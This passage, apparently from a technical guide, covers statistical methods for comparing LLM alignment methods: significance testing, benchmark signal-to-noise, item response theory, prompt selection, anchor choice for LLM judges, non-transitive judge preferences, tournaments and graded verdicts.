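If two scores have the same standard error s, each 95% interval extends 1.96s to either side, so the intervals don't overlap only when the gap exceeds 3.92s. But the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of √2 × s ≈ 1.41s, so a gap is significant at the 5% level once it reaches 1.96 × 1.41s ≈ 2.77s. A gap between 2.77s and 3.92s is significant but counts as a tie under the overlap rule. In the invented example, s is about 1.5 points, so a gap of 4.2 points is significant. W leads X by 5 points, so testing the difference separates them and raises separability from 67% to 83%.

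Requiring confidence intervals not to overlap is equivalent to testing at about the 0.6% level. If a true gap is just large enough for the ordinary test to detect it 80% of the time, the overlap rule detects it only about half the time. A paired test, which compares two models prompt by prompt, can often detect even smaller gaps.

The overlap rule's strictness has some use on a leaderboard, where 190 tests at the 5% level would produce nine or ten false differences even if all the models were equal. *AusClinBench* (2026) tests 28 models on Australian clinical policy. Of the 378 pairs, the overlap rule separated 155, and paired tests with a Holm correction, which uses stricter significance thresholds to account for the number of comparisons, separated 154. In BOBA, the correction cut the number of separated pairs from 26 to 17.

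In AusClinBench, GPT-6 Astra Pro scored 92.7% and Claude Fable 5 scored 82.2% on about 136 questions. The difference was not significant under either the overlap rule or the corrected test. But the gap is about 2.7 standard errors by the formula for independent scores, which would be significant if this were the only planned comparison. A team that sets out to compare one new method with DPO has only one planned comparison, so the overlap rule would needlessly reduce its statistical power.

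### Signal and noise

Bootstrapping the judgments doesn't capture how much a score varies during training or between training runs. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, measured this variation in pretraining, where developers often train small models on several datasets and hope that the best dataset for them is also the best for a large model. They define

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / mean score, across models

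noise = standard deviation / mean score, across the last few checkpoints of a model

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The team repeated training with new random starts and data orders, and found that variation between late checkpoints is a good substitute for variation between full runs and takes less compute to measure. If 25 models score between 40% and 46%, and the scores of a typical model's last checkpoints have a standard deviation of 0.5 points around the same mean, the means cancel and the signal-to-noise ratio is 6/0.5 = 12.

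To test the ratio, the team used existing small models and a larger one-billion-parameter model for each of 25 training datasets. Decision accuracy is the share of dataset pairs that the small and large models rank in the same order. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.791 with decision accuracy, so it accounts for about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy. Signal alone and noise alone correlated only weakly with decision accuracy.

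Heineman and colleagues then tried three ways to improve the ratio:

| Change | Effect on decision accuracy |
|---|---|
| Keep only the subtasks with the highest ratios | up 2.6 points on MMLU (16 subtasks), up 5 points on AutoBencher (6 subtasks) |
| Average each model's score over its last checkpoints | from 68.9% to 71.3% on a 30-task average |
| Replace accuracy with bits per byte | from 77.0% to 83.7% on a 30-task average |

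Bits per byte is the negative log of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, divided by the answer's length in bytes. It shows progress before a model can solve a problem. On the Minerva MATH problems, accuracy ranked 51% of pairs correctly, which is about chance, while bits per byte ranked 90% correctly.

The team also suggests that a low ratio may indicate poor questions, since 10 of the 20 MMLU subtasks with the most labelling errors were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. But MMLU has 57 subtasks, so about seven would be expected in both groups by chance.

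These are pretraining benchmarks with correct answers, and the results may not carry over to alignment. Open-ended prompts have no single correct answer whose probability could replace a judge's verdict. A team could still divide the spread in scores between alignment methods by the variation between checkpoints or, better, between repeated runs. The spread depends only on the highest and lowest scores, so one failed run would inflate it. Rafailov and colleagues found that many DPO runs peak early and then get worse, so some of the variation between late checkpoints is a trend rather than noise.

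*Benchmark^2* (2026) proposes a discriminability score that ignores noise altogether:

(standard deviation of scores / mean score) × √(share of pairs more than 2 points apart)

Values above 0.4 are meant to indicate good differentiation, and values below 0.2 very little. For the eight methods that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared, the score is about 0.01 on TL;DR and 0.09 on AlpacaEval 2. AlpacaEval 2 sensibly scores higher, but both values are far below 0.2, even though AlpacaEval 2 clearly separated pairwise from pointwise methods. The thresholds are probably unsuitable for models this similar. A 2-point gap also has the same effect on the score with 80 prompts as with 8,000.

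### Item response theory

Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, describes each prompt as well as each model. In its two-parameter form, the probability that a model succeeds on a prompt is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the prompt's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply success depends on ability. With a = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model with the prompt as the opponent. Success can mean a correct answer, a safe one or a win over the anchor. Take one model with an ability of 1.0 and another with 1.5:

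| Prompt | a | b | Weaker model succeeds | Stronger model succeeds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well matched | 2 | 1.25 | 38% | 62% | 24 points |
| Low discrimination | 0.5 | 1.25 | 47% | 53% | 6 points |
| Too easy | 2 | −2 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.2 points |

Fisher information measures how much a prompt helps to pin down a model's ability:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

A prompt's information is highest when its difficulty equals the model's ability, where it is a²/4. At that point, a prompt with a = 2 provides 1 unit of information and a prompt with a = 0.5 provides 0.0625, so it takes 16 of the weaker prompts to match one stronger prompt. The standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1/√(total information).

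To use this, researchers estimate a and b from the results of earlier models and then pick the most informative prompts. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) chose questions one at a time, updating the ability estimate after each answer. With a fiftieth of the questions, this gave MMLU results that varied less between checkpoints and better predicted rankings on a related benchmark than random sampling did. They traced the better prediction to the ability scale and the lower variation to the choice of questions. They fitted the statistical model to 102 language models and tested it on six pretraining runs, but left out models with post-training, the stage where alignment methods apply.

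*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied the same approach to six safety benchmarks, with between 29 and 82 models on each. On every benchmark where choosing prompts for each model reproduced the full ranking of held-out models with a correlation above 0.90, it needed at least 80% fewer prompts. On AIR-Bench 2024, a handful of the 5,694 prompts were enough. Using a fixed subset of prompts for all models reduced the number needed by almost as much. But a ranking with a correlation of 0.90 can still put many closely ranked models in the wrong order, so these results don't establish that such a subset could separate two similar alignment methods.

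The ability scale does less to solve the ceiling effect than its wide range of estimates suggests. On the Anthropic Red Team prompts, 67 of 77 models responded safely more than 95% of the time, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread arises because the scale stretches differences near 100%, as Elo points do. A model with a safety score of 0.957 gave 43 unsafe responses to 1,000 prompts and one with 0.999 gave only one, so their raw scores already differ by more than six standard errors. The ability scale also hardly changed the models' order, since ability and raw score had a rank correlation of at least 0.97 on every benchmark.

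Estimating the parameters takes a lot of data. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), researchers used more than 5,000 sets of model results for the benchmark metabench. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), a study of audio models, selection based on item response theory was fitted to results from only 12 models and did worse than simpler methods, possibly because it overfitted. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) notes that new benchmarks and safety-critical tasks may have no set of prompts with known parameters.

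A method that requires fewer resources uses only the two models being compared. Before anyone judges the answers, *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023) ranks prompts by how much the models' answers differ, measured by KL divergence computed from their output probabilities. The top 20% of prompts produced 54% fewer ties than a random selection. This is direct evidence from open-ended preference judgments, though fewer ties don't guarantee more accurate verdicts.

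### Do selected prompts give a fair picture?

Prompts that separate models well may be a poor sample of what people ask. Only 17.9% of 75,000 Chatbot Arena prompts had at least six of the seven qualities that Arena-Hard looks for. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria may favour technical subjects, and "Flirty Texting Strategies" was among the topics with low scores. A method that mainly improved everyday advice could show little or no gain on Arena-Hard.

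In the opening example, A's advantage is 15 points on hard prompts but 3 points in ordinary use. If the team used 400 hard prompts and 100 easy ones, then reweighted the results to match real use, the standard error of the 3-point advantage would be 2.6 points, compared with 2.2 for 500 ordinary prompts, because easy prompts make up most of real use and the team would have too few of them. It is better to use selected prompts to find out whether the methods differ and a random sample of real prompts to estimate how much users would benefit. If the intended use is narrow, the team can select prompts for that use instead. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2024) describes a large pool of test questions from which a biochemist, for instance, could retrieve those about antibodies.

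Selected questions can also depend too much on the models used to select them. Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *EffiEval*, argue that picking questions on which models differ most may bias the evaluation. They compared 17 models on 100 mathematics questions that tinyBenchmarks had selected using earlier models' results. The resulting ranking had an 89.5% correlation with the full benchmark's, while random sets of 100 averaged 95.3%. On three other benchmarks, the tinyBenchmarks questions did about as well as random ones or slightly better. Stronger evidence comes from *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026), which used weaker models to select questions and then tested the top 30% of models. This is like using last year's models to select prompts for comparing this year's. Random sampling beat every selection method except one.

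There is less evidence that selection favours one family of models. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) found that questions selected with Qwen3 models also improved discrimination among Qwen2.5 models on all six benchmarks, but selecting with Qwen2.5 itself worked better. Both families come from the same company, so this is a weak test of whether selection carries over to other families. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) left out one model family at a time when choosing a small set of tests to predict results on the rest. Predictions were mostly worse for the omitted family. On some benchmarks, though, omitting it barely changed which tests were chosen, so the worse predictions there came from the family's different behaviour, and including it in the selection would have made little difference.

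Selecting prompts after seeing the results is a more serious mistake. Suppose methods A and B are each compared with an anchor on 500 prompts. Only A beats the anchor on 30 prompts, only B does on 20, and A and B get the same result on the rest, so A's win rate is 2 points higher. If the team keeps only the 50 prompts where the results differ, A's win rate becomes 60% and B's 40%, a lead of 20 points. This larger lead rests on the same 50 results, and two equally good methods would split them at least that unevenly about 20% of the time. To avoid this, a team can choose its prompts using other models and fix the list before either method has answered. Ideally, those models come from several families and are about as strong as the ones the team wants to compare.

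## Choosing the model to compare against

Researchers use an anchor to save judgments. Comparing m methods directly takes m × (m − 1)/2 pairings, while comparing each one with an outside anchor takes m. On 500 prompts, with the judge seeing each pair of answers in both orders, ten methods need 45,000 judgments without an anchor and 10,000 with one.

The saving has a cost in sensitivity. Suppose method A would beat method B on 55% of prompts. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a team with 500 prompts and one judgment per pair of answers could expect these results:

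| Comparison | Expected result | Judgments | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A directly against B | A wins 55% | 500 | 2.2 |
| Both against an anchor as strong as B | A wins 55%, B wins 50% | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Both against an anchor that beats B 90% of the time | A wins 12%, B wins 10% | 1,000 | 1.0 |

The last row shows the ceiling effect at the other end of the scale. To match the evidence from the 500 judgments in the direct comparison, the team would need about 1,000 prompts (2,000 judgments) with the evenly matched anchor and 2,600 prompts (5,200 judgments) with the strong one. This calculation treats the two results against the anchor as independent. Two methods usually do well and badly on the same prompts, so a paired analysis would need somewhat fewer prompts.

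### Very strong and very weak anchors

Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested 22 models as anchors on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard v2.0, a newer version of the benchmark with 500 difficult questions and 250 creative writing tasks. As a reference for checking the anchors, they also had five open models judge every pair of the 22 on every prompt, which took 231 × 750 × 5 = 866,250 judgments.

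They rated an anchor by how well the ranking it produced matched the ranking from all pairs, using Kendall's correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the best anchor was Gemma 3 27B, with a τ of 0.957, meaning that only 5 of the 231 pairs were in the wrong order. The worst was OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22 models, with a τ of 0.818 and 21 pairs in the wrong order. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, was the second-worst anchor. Anchor quality formed an inverted U when plotted against the anchor's own rank, and the shape was the same with the other four judges.

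This happens because o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. On those prompts, a count of wins and losses can't tell the other models apart.

The team repeated the test on AlpacaEval with 11 older models and one judge. GPT-4 Turbo (Preview), probably the version AlpacaEval 2 uses, was the second-worst anchor, with 6 of 55 model pairs in the wrong order. Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2 72B each had one pair in the wrong order.

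A poor anchor also reduces agreement with people. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking fell from 0.581 with Qwen3 32B as the anchor to 0.324 with o3, a drop of 0.257. About 79% of model pairs were in the same order as in the human ranking with Qwen3 32B, and 66% with o3. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the drop as 0.19 in their text, which is the gap between o3 and Gemma 3 27B (0.514). Gemma 3 27B was the best anchor by the all-pairs ranking but only fifth best by the human one. The figure of 0.30 in their introduction matches a different judge, GPT-OSS 20B.

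They conclude that the anchor matters about as much as the judge. When they compared all pairs, the correlation with the human ranking differed by 0.18 between the best and worst of the five judges. Between the best and worst of the 22 anchors, it differed by 0.16 to 0.30, depending on the judge. But the range across 22 anchors will tend to be wider than the range across five judges, and it depends heavily on one anchor, o3. Without o3, the range with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge shrinks from 0.257 to 0.200.

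The average anchor had a correlation of 0.480 with the human ranking, almost as high as the 0.495 from comparing all pairs. So a team gets most of the benefit by avoiding a bad anchor. Finding the best one is harder, because it depends on which ranking the anchors are judged against. Qwen3 235B was the third-worst anchor when judged against the all-pairs ranking but the second best when judged against the human one.

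### Informativeness

Informativeness is the share of judgments against an anchor that give two models different verdicts. For n prompts and m models,

I = (number of cases in which two models get different verdicts on a prompt) / (n × m × (m − 1)/2)

The judges in this study chose from five verdicts, from −2 for a clear loss to the anchor, through 0 for a tie, to 2 for a clear win. Here are invented verdicts for three methods on four prompts, first against a strong anchor and then against a middling one:

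| Prompt | Strong anchor: A, B, C | Pairs that differ | Middling anchor: A, B, C | Pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2, −2, −2 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2, −2, −2 | 0 | 1, 1, −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1, −2, −2 | 2 | 1, −1, −2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1, −1, −1 | 2 | 2, 1, 1 | 2 |

Three methods form three pairs, so four prompts give 12 cases for each anchor. The strong anchor's informativeness is 4/12, or 33%, and the middling anchor's is 7/12, or 58%. B and C tie against the strong anchor because they get identical verdicts on all four prompts, but B does better than C on two prompts against the middling anchor.

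A middling anchor distinguishes more pairs of models than a very strong or very weak one. If k of m models beat the anchor on a prompt and the rest lose to it, k × (m − k) pairs of models get different verdicts. With 21 models, that is 110 of the 210 pairs when ten models win, 38 when two win, and none when they all lose. When the only verdicts are wins and losses, no anchor can therefore have an informativeness much above one half.

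With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, measured informativeness was 45.5% for o3, 50.9% for Llama 4 Maverick and 61.1% for o3 Mini, the highest. Values well above 50% are possible because the judge could also give ties and distinguish clear wins from slight ones. These extra verdicts matter most for o3. If it beat every other model on two-thirds of the prompts, wins and losses alone could give it an informativeness of at most 33%, so at least 12 points of its 45.5% would have to come from models that lost to it by different margins.

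Anchors with higher informativeness tended to produce rankings closer to the all-pairs ranking, and informativeness accounted for about 59% of the variation in that agreement. But informativeness doesn't measure whether the verdicts are right. A judge that picked one of the five verdicts at random would give two models different verdicts 80% of the time, a higher rate than for any anchor in the study. Informativeness is therefore useful for comparing anchors under the same judge but poorly suited to comparing judges.

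### How many prompts an anchor needs

Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculated how many prompts it takes to show that one model is better than another when both have faced the same anchor. They used a sign test, which ignores prompts where the two models get the same verdict and counts how often each model does better on the rest. The test was one-sided at the 5% level, with 80% power. To get the total, they divided the number of informative prompts by the informativeness of the anchor:

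| Better model's share of informative prompts | Informative prompts needed | Total at 61% informativeness | Total at 45% informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 617 | 1,012 | 1,372 |
| 60% | 153 | 251 | 341 |
| 65% | 67 | 110 | 149 |
| 70% | 37 | 61 | 83 |
| 75% | 23 | 38 | 52 |

For a 55% share, even the best anchor requires more than the 750 prompts in Arena-Hard v2.0, and o3 requires nearly twice as many. At 60% or more, the benchmark is large enough with any of the anchors.

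Comparing close methods may take even more prompts. A two-sided test, which allows for either model to be better, needs about 780 informative prompts instead of 617, or roughly 1,740 in total with o3. The informativeness figures are also averages over all pairs of models, including very unequal ones. Two versions of DPO trained from the same base model probably get the same verdict more often than an average pair.

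The Wilcoxon signed-rank test needs fewer prompts than the sign test because it uses the size of each win. It ranks prompts by the difference between the two verdicts and gives larger differences more weight. A prompt where A clearly beats the anchor and B clearly loses to it counts for more than one where A wins slightly and B ties. Simulating this test on verdicts from their own data, the team found that detecting a 5-point edge took 930 prompts at an average informativeness of 54%, compared with 1,143 for the sign test. That is about a fifth fewer, but still more than the benchmark has. The comparison is rough because the 930 comes from a simulation and the 1,143 from a formula.

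### When preferences go round in a circle

A ranking based on each method's results against an anchor assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats the anchor and the anchor beats B, then A would beat B. Xu, Ruis and colleagues tested this assumption in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), using 20 models and the 805 AlpacaEval prompts. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers twice in each order, and the team averaged the four probabilities it gave for the first model being better. They treated an average above 0.525 as a win, below 0.475 as a loss and anything between as a tie. For each group of three models, they counted the prompts on which the three results were inconsistent.

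Results were inconsistent on 4.0% of prompts with three models far apart in quality, and on 8.5% with three similar models. Most of these cases involved ties, as when A beats B but both tie with C, rather than circles, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Removing the tie band leaves only the circles, which occurred on 0.25% of prompts (2) with the unequal models and 2.9% (23) with the similar ones. Circles were much more common among similar models but still rare, since deciding each of the three comparisons by coin flip would produce a circle 25% of the time.

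A judge can produce a circle without being careless. Suppose it picks whichever answer is better on at least two of three criteria, and ranks three answers like this:

| | Accuracy | Detail | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| B | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| C | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |

A beats B on accuracy and detail, B beats C on accuracy and tone, and C beats A on detail and tone. This circle only happens when each answer has its own strengths. If A were best on all three criteria, it would beat both of the others.

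A majority of people can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, even if each person ranks the options consistently. In a simulation, *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) found that about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings of three options led to a circular majority like this. Circular verdicts from a judge may therefore reflect real human disagreement.

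Sensitivity to the order of the answers also contributes. With the three similar models, swapping the answers changed at least one verdict on 67 of the 68 inconsistent prompts. This doesn't prove that order is the main cause, because order affects a judge most when the answers are similar, which is also when circles are most likely. But averaging over both orders cut inconsistent results by 17% to 44% compared with picking an order at random. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning first made verdicts more stable under swapping but raised the number of inconsistent prompts from 68 to 153.

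*Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that circles are common and that weaker judges produce more of them. Some of the evidence about weaker judges depends on how ties are treated. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found inconsistent results on 21% to 23% of prompts, but on at most 2% without the tie band. The judge often chose an answer because of its position, so averaging its results over the two orders gave a value near 0.5, inside the tie band.

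*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) found similar rates on a different task. Four other judges compared eight summaries of each of 30 documents for coherence, and between 0.8% and 4.1% of triples formed a circle. The paper emphasises that a third to a half of the documents had at least one circle, but eight summaries form 56 triples, so even a low rate per triple will affect many documents. More worryingly, Mistral Small produced circles in 30% of triples on one document, more than random choices would produce.

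These inconsistencies matter for comparing methods only if they persist in the overall win rates. Xu and colleagues found no circle among the win rates of their 20 models, but they did find smaller departures from the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4 Turbo won 50% of the time against GPT-4o, which won 68% of the time against Claude 3 Opus. Under Bradley-Terry, log-odds add along such a chain, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%.

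A few points are enough to swap two close models. When the team used each of the 20 models as the anchor in turn, only 20% of models kept the same position in all 20 rankings, and pairs of rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Some of this variation is probably noise, since models with nearly equal win rates would also trade places on a new set of prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues accept that individual verdicts can be circular but argue that averaging over hundreds of prompts makes the ranking a reasonable approximation. The overall win rates contain no circles, which supports their argument as long as readers don't rely much on the order of closely ranked models.

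### What a tournament gains and costs

The alternative to a single anchor is to have the models face many opponents. In a round-robin tournament, every model meets every other, and the Bradley-Terry model turns the results into one strength per model. Xu and colleagues compared this with AlpacaEval's single anchor, using Chatbot Arena's human ranking as the reference:

| Agreement with the human ranking | One anchor | Round robin |
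|---|---|---|
| Spearman, raw | 81.4% | 85.4% |
| Spearman, length-controlled | 95.0% | 96.4% |
| Kendall, raw | 63.2% | 68.4% |
| Kendall, length-controlled | 82.1% | 86.3% |

Twenty models form 190 pairs, so each Kendall figure can be converted to a number of pairs ranked in the wrong order. With the single anchor, length control reduced that number from 35 to 17 and needed no extra judgments. Replacing the single anchor with the tournament took ten times as many judgments and reduced it only from 35 to 30 without length control, and from 17 to 13 with it. A difference of four or five pairs may be partly chance.

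The benefit comes from the variety of opponents rather than from the Bradley-Terry model. Fitting Bradley-Terry sets each LLM's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. If every pair of LLMs has been compared equally often, an LLM with more wins always gets a higher strength, so the ranking is the same as by win rate. Gupta and Kumar got identical agreement with human rankings from the two methods for all four judges. Bradley-Terry is necessary when LLMs have faced different opponents, because a win over a strong opponent should count for more.

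That is the situation in adaptive tournaments, which save judgments by choosing informative opponents. In the version that Xu and colleagues propose, called SWIM, a new model first meets a random opponent on all the prompts. The Bradley-Terry strengths are then updated, and the next opponent is the one closest in strength that it hasn't met. With M models already ranked, this takes about log₂ M pairings:

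| Design | Pairings to rank 20 models | Pairings to add one more |
|---|---|---|
| One of the models as anchor | 19 | 1 |
| SWIM | 65 | 5 |
| Round robin | 190 | 20 |

SWIM agreed with the human ranking almost as well as the full round robin did. *Decentralized Arena* (Yin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar idea to rank 66 models. It places a new model by binary search, compares it with its nearest neighbours, and uses the other models as judges. Its ranking had a Spearman correlation of 97.4% with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 93.5% for AlpacaEval 2. However, it also used different prompts and many more judges than AlpacaEval 2, so the tournament may not explain the higher correlation.

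The best tournament format is unclear. *PsychePass* (2026), which evaluates models as therapists, used a Swiss-system tournament, in which models with similar records meet in each round. Four rounds gave rankings close to those from a full round robin at about half the cost. In *ArenaRL* (2026), Swiss rounds did worse than a round robin, while seeded single elimination did nearly as well. But *ArenaRL* used tournaments to produce training rewards and measured the quality of the trained model, so its result may not apply to evaluation.

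Adaptive tournaments also complicate the statistics, because earlier results determine which pairs of models meet. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the analysis has to account for this. If preferences don't follow Bradley-Terry exactly, a model's strength is only the best fit to the pairs included, so a fit to close neighbours can differ from a fit to all pairs. The paper therefore defines the target as the best fit with every pair weighted equally and corrects the estimates toward it.

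The extra judgments may be better spent on more prompts. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) ranked 18 models on the Arena-Hard prompts. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, comparing all pairs gave a Spearman correlation of 93.8% with Chatbot Arena, and comparing each model only with an anchor, GPT-4-0314, gave 92.8%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the anchor did slightly better than all pairs. For a fixed number of judgments, agreement with Chatbot Arena was highest with more prompts and fewer comparisons on each. The choice of anchor may explain why this seems to conflict with the gains from a round robin. GPT-4-0314 was probably fairly close to the middle of the 18 models, since it ranked seventh of 20 in the similar set that Xu and colleagues used.

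None of these designs makes the judge better at ranking models of similar strength. In the same study, one of the AlpacaEval setups with GPT-4o as the judge lost about 25 points of Kendall correlation when restricted to pairs of models within about 40 rating points of each other.

### Which comparison to use

A team with two or three methods should compare them directly with each other. Three methods form three pairs, so direct comparison takes no more judgments than comparing each method with an outside anchor, and every judgment is about a difference the team cares about.

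Many alignment papers need only direct comparisons, even when they test more than two methods, because their main claim is that a new method improves on an existing one. If the claim is about DPO, the natural comparison is with a well-tuned DPO model trained from the same starting point. The team can then add other pairs, such as the new method against a cheaper version of it. If one variant beats DPO 56% of the time and another 54%, those win rates are weak evidence of which variant is better, so the team should compare the two directly before ranking them.

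To rank four or more methods on a limited budget, the team needs a mid-ranked method from its own set as the anchor. The standard anchors are often far too strong. The 8B models that Gorbatovski and colleagues compared won at most about 28% of the time against them. A DPO model of the same size would probably separate such methods better. However, the 22 models in the anchor study were mostly unrelated systems, and nobody in these studies tested anchors on variants of a single base model. The team can still report the standard benchmark result so that readers can compare it with earlier papers.

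A small pilot can help a team choose the anchor. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated informativeness from only ten prompts, and with eight or more models, their estimates correlated at 0.91 or higher with the values from the full benchmark. The pilot also reliably placed the strongest and weakest models among the three least informative anchors. A team that tries several anchors on the full benchmark could pick the one that favours its own method, so it is safest to run the pilot on separate prompts and settle on the anchor before the main evaluation. Reporting informativeness alongside win rates lets readers judge how many prompts could have shown a difference.

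A round robin makes sense when the full ranking matters and judgments are cheap. For ten methods, it costs about five times as much as using one anchor from the set, so the team should first check whether the same money would buy enough new prompts to tell the closest methods apart. An adaptive tournament suits a growing leaderboard because it avoids comparing each new model with all the others.

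## Keeping the size of each preference

Win rate ignores the size of each win and loss, so it can conflict with the mean score difference. Suppose a judge grades two models on 100 prompts. Model A scores 1 point higher than model B on 60 prompts and 3 points lower on the other 40. A's win rate is 60%, but its mean difference from B is (60 × 1 − 40 × 3)/100 = −0.6 points. The win rate is two standard errors above 50% and the mean difference is three standard errors below zero, so neither result looks like noise.

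Which model is better depends on how much a large loss matters compared with a small win. A is better if each of its losses counts for less than 1.5 wins, and worse if each counts for more. The win rate counts a loss as equal to one win, and the mean difference counts it as equal to three. Any metric that keeps the size of a preference needs a source for its scale, such as the judge's choice of words, the judge's probabilities, a reward model or the trained model itself.

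### Graded verdicts

A team can ask the judge whether the better answer is slightly or much better. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *WildBench*, did this for 1,024 tasks from real chatbot conversations, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A model earns 1 for a much better answer, 0.5 for a slightly better one, 0 for a tie, and −0.5 or −1 for a slightly or much worse one. The metric is the average:

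reward = (much better − much worse + ½ × (slightly better − slightly worse)) / n

If a 1-point gap counts as slight (weight 0.5) and a 3-point gap as large (weight 1), A's reward in the opening example is (60 × 0.5 − 40 × 1)/100 = −0.10. Raising the slight weight to 0.7 would change the reward to +0.02. The weights are a convention, so a team should check whether its conclusion holds under other reasonable weights.

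Grading wins by size also lets a team discount only the doubtful ones. In WildBench, a slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is longer by more than a set number of characters, but a large win still counts as a win.

WildBench's reward agreed closely with human votes. For 14 models, its Kendall correlation with Chatbot Arena's ratings on hard English prompts was 0.912, so about 4 of the 91 model pairs were in the wrong order. Arena-Hard had about 5 wrong and AlpacaEval 2's raw win rate about 6. This is only weak evidence about the effect of graded verdicts, since Arena-Hard also uses a five-point scale. WildBench also differs from both in its prompts, its use of three comparison models instead of one, and the checklist it gives the judge for each task.

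A direct test of the number of options went against grading. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges compare pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. They used RewardBench, a set of 2,985 labelled pairs, and 1,132 MT-Bench pairs on which the human judges were unanimous. A tie earned half a point. With Llama 3.1 8B as the judge, accuracy fell as the options increased:

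| Options for the judge | RewardBench | MT-Bench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 74.2% | 80.0% |
| Better, tie or worse | 73.2% | 78.1% |
| Five graded verdicts | 70.0% | 77.1% |

This test gives credit only for naming the right winner, so it can measure how much accuracy a judge loses by giving graded verdicts, but not what the grades add. The loss is real, at least for a small judge. However, graded verdicts let Don-Yehiya and colleagues use the Wilcoxon test, which needed about a fifth fewer prompts than counting wins. A team could try to get both benefits by asking for the winner first and the size of the win in a separate question.

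### Why averages of 1-to-10 grades separate methods badly

When each answer is graded alone, similar methods often end up with nearly the same average. This happens even though the grades seem to keep even more information, because they show how good both answers were as well as the gap between them.

*Adaptive Preference Optimization with Uncertainty-aware Utility Anchor* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) compares UAPO, a training method that learns a threshold between good and bad answers for each prompt, with older methods. On Llama 3 8B, DPO and four related methods all scored 8.2 on MT-Bench, but their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 ranged from 34.1% to 48.0%. Before preference training, the model scored 8.1 on MT-Bench and had a win rate of 26.0%, so judging by MT-Bench alone, the training had hardly any effect.

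One cause is that judges use only a small part of the scale. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 nano's scores for 480 answers with labels from GPT-5, which served as a more trusted reference. GPT-4.1 nano gave 61% of the answers a score of exactly 0.85, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.39 with GPT-5's. When two answers had the same score, GPT-5's preference between them was close to a coin flip, so the ties hid real differences in quality.

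Stretching the scale after grading doesn't help, and neither does converting win rates to Elo points. WildBench also has a 1-to-10 score. Lin and colleagues subtract 5 from each grade and double the result, which doubles both the gap between models and its standard error.

Averages can also disagree with win rates about which method is better. Wang, Jia and colleagues trained DPO and SimPO models on ordinary preference pairs and on "multiple" data, in which each preferred answer comes with three rejected ones. The table shows SimPO's result minus DPO's:

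| Base model and data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, pairs | +8.5 | +13.8 | +6.5 | −0.4 |
| Mistral 7B, multiple | −2.5 | +5.5 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, pairs | +8.9 | +7.7 | −6.2 | −0.8 |
| Llama 3 8B, multiple | +2.4 | +3.6 | −2.6 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, pairs | +3.8 | +1.6 | −0.6 | +0.1 |

SimPO has the higher raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 in all five rows and the lower MT-Bench score in four. Wang, Jia and colleagues attribute the inconsistency of MT-Bench to randomness in its scoring. As an example, they show two judgments of the same model on the same question, one giving a grade of 5 and the other a 4.

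That example can't account for the gaps in the table, because changing one of 160 grades by one point moves the average by only 0.006. Even if every grade varied between runs of the judge with a standard deviation of 1 point, the difference between two models would have a standard error of 0.11. The choice of questions is a bigger source of noise, because there are only 80. If the gap between two models has a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, the standard error is 0.22, and a difference of 0.4 would not be significant. All five rows use the same 80 questions, so the repeated result doesn't rule out noise from the choice of questions.

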